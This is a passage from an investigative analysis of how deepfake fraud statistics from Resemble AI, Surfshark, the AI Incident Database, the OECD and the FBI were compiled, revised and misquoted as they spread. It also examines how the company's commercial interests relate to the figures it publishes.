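The count for 2024 rose by 166% between the first version and the last, while the losses for that year fell by 7%. So the added incidents added little to the losses, and Surfshark must have removed or reduced some of the larger losses. The early 2026 version already covered all of 2025, yet the total for that year has more than doubled since. The count for the first half of 2025 has probably fallen. If it were still the original 580, the third quarter would account for only 71 of the 651 incidents through September,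 while Resemble AI reported 2,031 for that quarter.

In the first version, Surfshark attributed $139 million to criminals who used deepfakes to pass identity checks, but $138.5 million of this appears to be an estimate of "potential losses" in Indonesia, not money actually lost. That estimate is about 15% of the $897 million Surfshark said deepfake fraud had cost. Surfshark also counted a $35 million transfer by a bank manager whom it placed in Hong Kong. The details of that case, a director's cloned voice and supporting emails, match the 2020 fraud, so it was circulating among compilers well before Resemble AI's third report.

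### Counts from outside the press-based datasets' overlap

The AI Incident Database on its own gives a much lower number. Researchers at Cybernews, a technology news site, counted 346 AI incidents in it for 2025, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*. Deepfakes were involved in 179 of them, including 107 of the 132 frauds. That deepfake total is about a ninth of Resemble AI's count, partly because the database is selective. Its editors generally leave out political satire, as Atherton (2026) explained in *AI Incident Roundup*. They also record some large campaigns, such as the adverts that defrauded 5,000 Swedish investors, as one incident.

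The count of 179 may also rise as older incidents are added. Atherton's list of 108 incidents added between November 2025 and January 2026 includes a scam against an Ottawa couple dated October 2023 and an election deepfake from 2020. A count of any given year's incidents will therefore be different a few months later.

The OECD's monitor has a different weakness because it groups news coverage automatically. OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), an entry from July 2026, records a set of national fraud statistics, including $893 million in American losses, as a single event. Anyone who copied that figure into a list of individual cases would be adding a country's annual total. Surfshark evidently didn't, because its total for American losses since 2020 is only $705 million.

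The $893 million figure originally comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which is based on complaints that victims file with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893,346,472, including $632 million from investment scams. This is a US agency's figure, whereas Resemble AI and Surfshark cover the world. It also covers every use of AI in crime, including chatbots that write a scammer's messages, and the FBI doesn't say how much of the money involved deepfakes.

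SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) pointed out that the FBI's number depends on what victims notice. Complaints that mentioned AI covered about 7% of the money lost to investment fraud, but many other victims may not have realised that a video or a chat partner was fake. Some could have wrongly blamed AI for an ordinary scam.

Even so, the complaints give an idea of the cases that never make the news. The average loss was about $40,000 per AI-related complaint, compared with $23 million per incident with a known loss in Resemble AI's annual report. The FBI also received 135 AI-related complaints about business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Their average loss was about $224,000, compared with more than $6 million for the dozen corporate frauds with a known loss that Resemble AI recorded.

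## Who repeats the figures, and what Resemble AI gains from them

Journalists, other detection companies and a parliamentary research service have repeated Resemble AI's figures. Most named the company, but few passed on its caveats. Resemble AI also got one widely repeated figure wrong. In December 2025 it put that year's losses from deepfake fraud at $1.56 billion, but about a third of the losses in the study it cited came from earlier years. The company sells protection against deepfakes and so benefits from large figures, which is a reason to check them but doesn't show that they are false.

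### How the $200 million figure spread

In the *Q1 2025 Deepfake Incident Report*, Solberg wrote that "documented" losses exceeded $200 million in the first quarter of 2025. The word limits the claim to published sums, and Resemble AI kept the word on its web page about the findings, *Q1 2025 AI Deepfake Threats*. Solberg also ended by warning that many incidents go unreported.

The entertainment trade paper *Variety* covered the report on 17 April 2025 in *Deepfake-Enabled Fraud Has Already Caused $200 Million in Financial Losses in 2025* (Giardina, 2025). The article named Resemble AI in its opening sentence but left out the word "documented", referring only to "financial losses". Five days later, Security Magazine also named the company and left out "documented". It added that impersonations of public figures had led to at least $350 million in losses, which is more than the total it gave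 for all deepfake fraud. Solberg's text has no such figure. The $350 million may come from another source or cover a longer period, but the magazine didn't explain it.

eSecurity Planet's *AI Deepfake Scams Surge* (2025) was more careful. It named Resemble AI, gave the number of incidents and quoted the sentence about losses with "documented" intact.

*Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive*, an article by Ben Colman on the World Economic Forum's website, gives the $200 million in losses without mentioning Resemble AI. Colman runs Reality Defender, which also sells deepfake detection. Solberg's count was worldwide, with only 38% of the incidents in North America, and the largest loss in his timeline went to call centres in Georgia, the country. But Colman's sentence begins with a 1,740% rise in deepfake fraud in North America, so a reader would naturally take the losses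 to be North American too.

Ken Jon Miyachi, a co-founder of the detection company Bitmind, changed the meaning of the figures in *Deepfake scams cost $200M*, a guest post for the cryptocurrency site CryptoSlate. He wrote that "163 deepfake scammers" took the money in the first four months of 2025. The 163 were incidents of every kind, and only 23% of them, about 37, involved financial fraud, a percentage Miyachi himself gave later in the post. One incident can also involve many scammers, as the Georgian operation did with a whole call centre. Solberg's loss figure covered three months, not four.

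Solberg's claim that 68% of deepfakes are nearly indistinguishable from genuine media changed in a similar way. eSecurity Planet dropped "nearly" and wrote that 68% of video deepfakes can't be told apart from real footage. Miyachi wrote that 68% of individuals can't tell fake material from real, a claim about people's abilities that Solberg never made.

Security Magazine, eSecurity Planet, Colman and Miyachi all left out the warning about unreported incidents. The omission didn't inflate the figure, since the warning implies that real losses were higher. None of the four mentioned that Solberg's timeline accounts for only about $36 million of the $200 million, which would have been a more useful caveat and which they could have worked out from the report.

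By September 2025 the figure had reached the automated incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A San Francisco Gate article had repeated the figure, and the monitor logged the article as an AI incident, although it was general advice about scammers' tactics (OECD, 2025).

### Use in a parliamentary paper

Resemble AI supplied the research service of the New South Wales parliament in Australia with a briefing for *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026). In it, the company counted 1,722 incidents in 2025: 616 against private citizens, 456 against public figures, 453 political deepfakes and 197 against enterprises.

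The paper came out in April 2026, a month after Resemble AI published a total of 1,567 for the same year. The briefing covered the period up to January 2026, so its total probably came from an older version of the count. Members of parliament who read the paper saw a total 10% higher than the one the company had published.

The briefing also casts doubt on the political figures that Resemble AI published in 2025. It lists 65 political deepfakes for February, the busiest month, so no quarter can have had more than 195. The third-quarter report had 482, and the funding announcement in December had 656 for the year to date. The briefing's four categories add up to its total, so each incident apparently has one label. Categories could overlap in the third-quarter report, which could explain part of the difference.

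Roth and Gotsis handled the data more carefully than the trade press did. They described what Resemble AI sells and noted that there is no single authoritative source on how common deepfakes are. They also cited two academics, Birrer and Just, who advise caution with all existing data on the subject, without singling out Resemble AI. But in the "key points" at the front of the paper, which legislators are most likely to read, they attribute the 453 political deepfakes only to "another database".

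The paper's other source was the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, a university and private-sector project with 2,201 political deepfakes since 2017. Roth and Gotsis found one Australian case in it, then listed several others that the press had reported but the database lacked. Anyone could check Resemble AI's public database for gaps in the same way, using a country whose cases they know well.

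Researchers can also get fraud figures from official complaints. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a paper on tracking AI harms over time, uses FBI figures for investment fraud.

### The $1.56 billion "in 2025 alone"

The $1.56 billion figure was originally a cumulative total of losses from deepfake fraud since 2019, which Surfshark calculated in October 2025 partly from Resemble AI's database. BusinessDay, which named both of Surfshark's data sources, reported $130 million for 2019 to 2023, almost $400 million for 2024 and more than $1 billion for 2025. The detection industry's trade press also reported the split. Biometric Update's *‘Industrialized deception’ of deepfakes makes 2025 tipping point for detection market* attributed €860 million of the €1.3 billion total to 2025.

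On 7 December Resemble AI announced that it had raised $13 million from investors including Google's AI Futures Fund and Okta Ventures, bringing its total funding to $25 million. In the announcement, *Resemble AI Secures $13M to Combat Rising AI Generated Threats*, Ahmed (2025) wrote that deepfake fraud had caused $1.56 billion in losses "in 2025 alone". This overstated Surfshark's figure for the year by about $530 million, or roughly half.

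The mistake looks like a misreading. In IT-Online's report of the Surfshark study, "in 2025 alone" refers to the $1 billion, and whoever wrote the announcement may have attached it to the larger number. Resemble AI repeated the error in a press release the next day, but added a footnote that linked to Surfshark's study. There, the company disclosed that the study used data from the AI Incident Database and Resemble AI. A reporter who followed the link could have found the correct figure for 2025.

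Trade outlets repeated the figure. SiliconANGLE's *Resemble AI hauls in $13M for its different approach to deepfake detection* (2025) gave $1.56 billion as losses "this year" and credited Surfshark alone. It placed the figure right after a sentence saying that Resemble AI's technology is urgently needed, and did not tell readers that the evidence for this need came partly from the company. PYMNTS's *Resemble AI Raises $13 Million to Tackle 'Deepfake Crisis'* attributed the claim to the company but quoted it without a correction.

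Resemble AI was therefore repeating a figure, credited to Surfshark, that came partly from its own database. Surfshark had merged that data with a second database, but its total still can't serve as independent confirmation of Resemble AI's data. If Resemble AI entered an old case as a new one and Surfshark didn't notice, the same error would appear in both companies' figures.

Resemble AI's annual report, published three months later, put 2025 losses at $1.28 billion, $280 million less than the $1.56 billion in the December announcement. Surfshark has since raised its estimate for the year to $2.52 billion, so the December figure may prove too low, but the cited study had not found that 2025 losses were $1.56 billion. Other vendors have distinguished the overall total from the 2025 portion. *Deepfake Fraud Causes Billions in Losses* (2026), from the security training company KnowBe4, reported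 a later Surfshark total of $2.19 billion and separately gave the 2025 portion as $1.65 billion.

A forecast in the same announcement also changed meaning as it spread, though this time Resemble AI was not at fault. The company cited a prediction by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could enable $40 billion of fraud in the United States by 2027. SiliconANGLE called this a forecast of "deepfake-related fraud" and left out the country. Fraudsters also use generative AI to write phishing emails and scam messages, so the original forecast covers much more than deepfakes.

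### What the figures help to sell

Resemble AI uses its incident counts as a sales argument. In the December release, the company predicted that governments would require deepfake detection on official video calls and called this a "$500M+ procurement opportunity". The footnote to that prediction cites the 656 political incidents, which don't measure what governments would pay. The company also cited its 363 corporate incidents to support a prediction that insurers might charge more to businesses without deepfake detection or refuse to cover them.

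The third-quarter report ends with a sales pitch, which is unusual for a report on the extent of a problem. Resemble AI wrote that the quarter's events "validate Resemble AI's strategic pivot" towards detection for large organisations, and that the crisis had brought "unprecedented demand" for its product.

In the same conclusion, Resemble AI promises real-time detection with "94-96% accuracy" through ensemble methods, behavioural biometrics and daily updates. Colman gave the same range and the same three techniques in his article for the World Economic Forum, but he was describing the field in general. He added that the systems reach this accuracy "under optimal conditions" and that the accuracy of leading detectors falls by 45–50% on real-world deepfakes. Resemble AI included neither qualification. The two texts may share a source, but the overlap makes it doubtful that the range came from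 a test of Resemble AI's own model.

Solberg's first report was more restrained, but the first of its three recommended "pillars" also suited the company. That pillar was more investment in detection, along with standards for watermarking, which means hiding a signal in synthetic media so that software can recognise it later. Resemble AI sells both detection and watermarking. Solberg's other recommendations, such as consistent laws and better media education, would bring the company no obvious revenue.

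Resemble AI announced its annual report on 26 March 2026 together with a free browser extension for checking media, a bot that answers the question "is this fake?" on X, and three new features for business customers. SecurityBrief UK put the detector ahead of the report in its headline. The sign-up form for the full methodology includes the line "unsubscribe any time", which suggests that readers' email addresses also go on a mailing list. Companies often collect sales contacts this way, but here readers must provide their email address before they can check the count.

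### Counting a competitor's misuse

In its second-quarter report, Resemble AI wrote that ElevenLabs was the most frequently cited voice-cloning platform, "appearing in 89 documented cases". Resemble AI didn't mention in that passage that it was also selling voice cloning at the time, in direct competition with ElevenLabs.

The count of 89 is hard to assess. It would be 18% of the quarter's incidents if the total was 487 and 39% if it was 226. Victims of a cloned voice seldom know which software produced it, and the report doesn't explain how the company identified the tool. "Cited" may mean only that a news story mentioned ElevenLabs. The only fraud the company names among the 89 is the Brad Pitt romance scam, but its account of that case describes fake images and videos and no cloned voice. The report also gives no figures for other voice tools, including Resemble AI's. Even an accurate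 count might only reflect that ElevenLabs has more users.

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, had compared the two companies' safeguards in March 2025. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami named the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only asked users to tick a box confirming that they had the speaker's permission.

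Resemble AI did somewhat better. It required customers to record the voice live instead of uploading a file, but the testers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. Only Descript, which made the speaker read out a specific consent statement, had a safeguard that was harder to defeat. Consumer Reports had counted four companies that failed to take basic steps, while NBC counted five with easily bypassed protections because it included Resemble AI. A Resemble AI spokesperson told NBC that the company had "robust safeguards".

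Consumer Reports credited Resemble AI and Descript with making misuse harder. Biometric Update's *Hi mom its me voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection* quotes Consumer Reports' view that "imperfect safeguards are better than none". Resemble AI thus had some grounds for presenting itself as more careful than ElevenLabs. But Consumer Reports' test measured how easily someone could misuse each product, so it doesn't support the count of 89 cases, which is supposed to measure how often misuse happened.

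### The case for Resemble AI's counts

When Resemble AI began publishing its reports, little other data existed. NBC Miami noted in its coverage of the safeguards test that there was little research on how often scammers use AI in audio fraud. The FBI's first annual report with a section on AI came out in April 2026, a year after Solberg's, and gave politicians an official figure to cite. According to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*, Senator Maggie Hassan cited the FBI's $893 million figure that month in letters asking ElevenLabs and three other voice companies how they prevent fraud.

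Official statistics don't establish the size of the problem either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* shows how much the total depends on the definition. Losses in investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI were $632 million in 2025. Losses from a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with synthetic media were $7.28 billion, including cases where the victim didn't mention AI. The money lost to deepfakes could be anywhere in that range, or below it if most of the complaints that mentioned AI were about chatbots.

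The counts also cover harms that fraud statistics leave out. Only 330 of the 1,567 incidents in the annual report were frauds. A schoolgirl whose classmates make fake nude pictures of her, or a politician who appears in a fabricated video, has usually lost no money. Readers will learn little from the FBI's figures about how often the press reports such cases, and in which countries, but may learn a good deal from Resemble AI's database.

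Resemble AI warns in every quarterly report that incidents go unreported, and it discloses in its annual report that more than 80% of incidents came without a loss figure. It uses the missing figures to argue that the true toll is "likely far greater", but it doesn't warn that money lost in earlier years, or frauds in which deepfakes played a minor part, could inflate its totals.

Resemble AI's commercial interest in its figures doesn't make them false. The company knows the technology well, and it went against that interest when it published a lower count for all of 2025 in its annual report than it had already announced for one quarter. The interest matters most for figures that outsiders can't check, such as the 89 ElevenLabs cases and the $164 million in first-quarter losses that Solberg didn't itemise. Outsiders can look up the incidents in the public database and judge whether each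 one belongs there.
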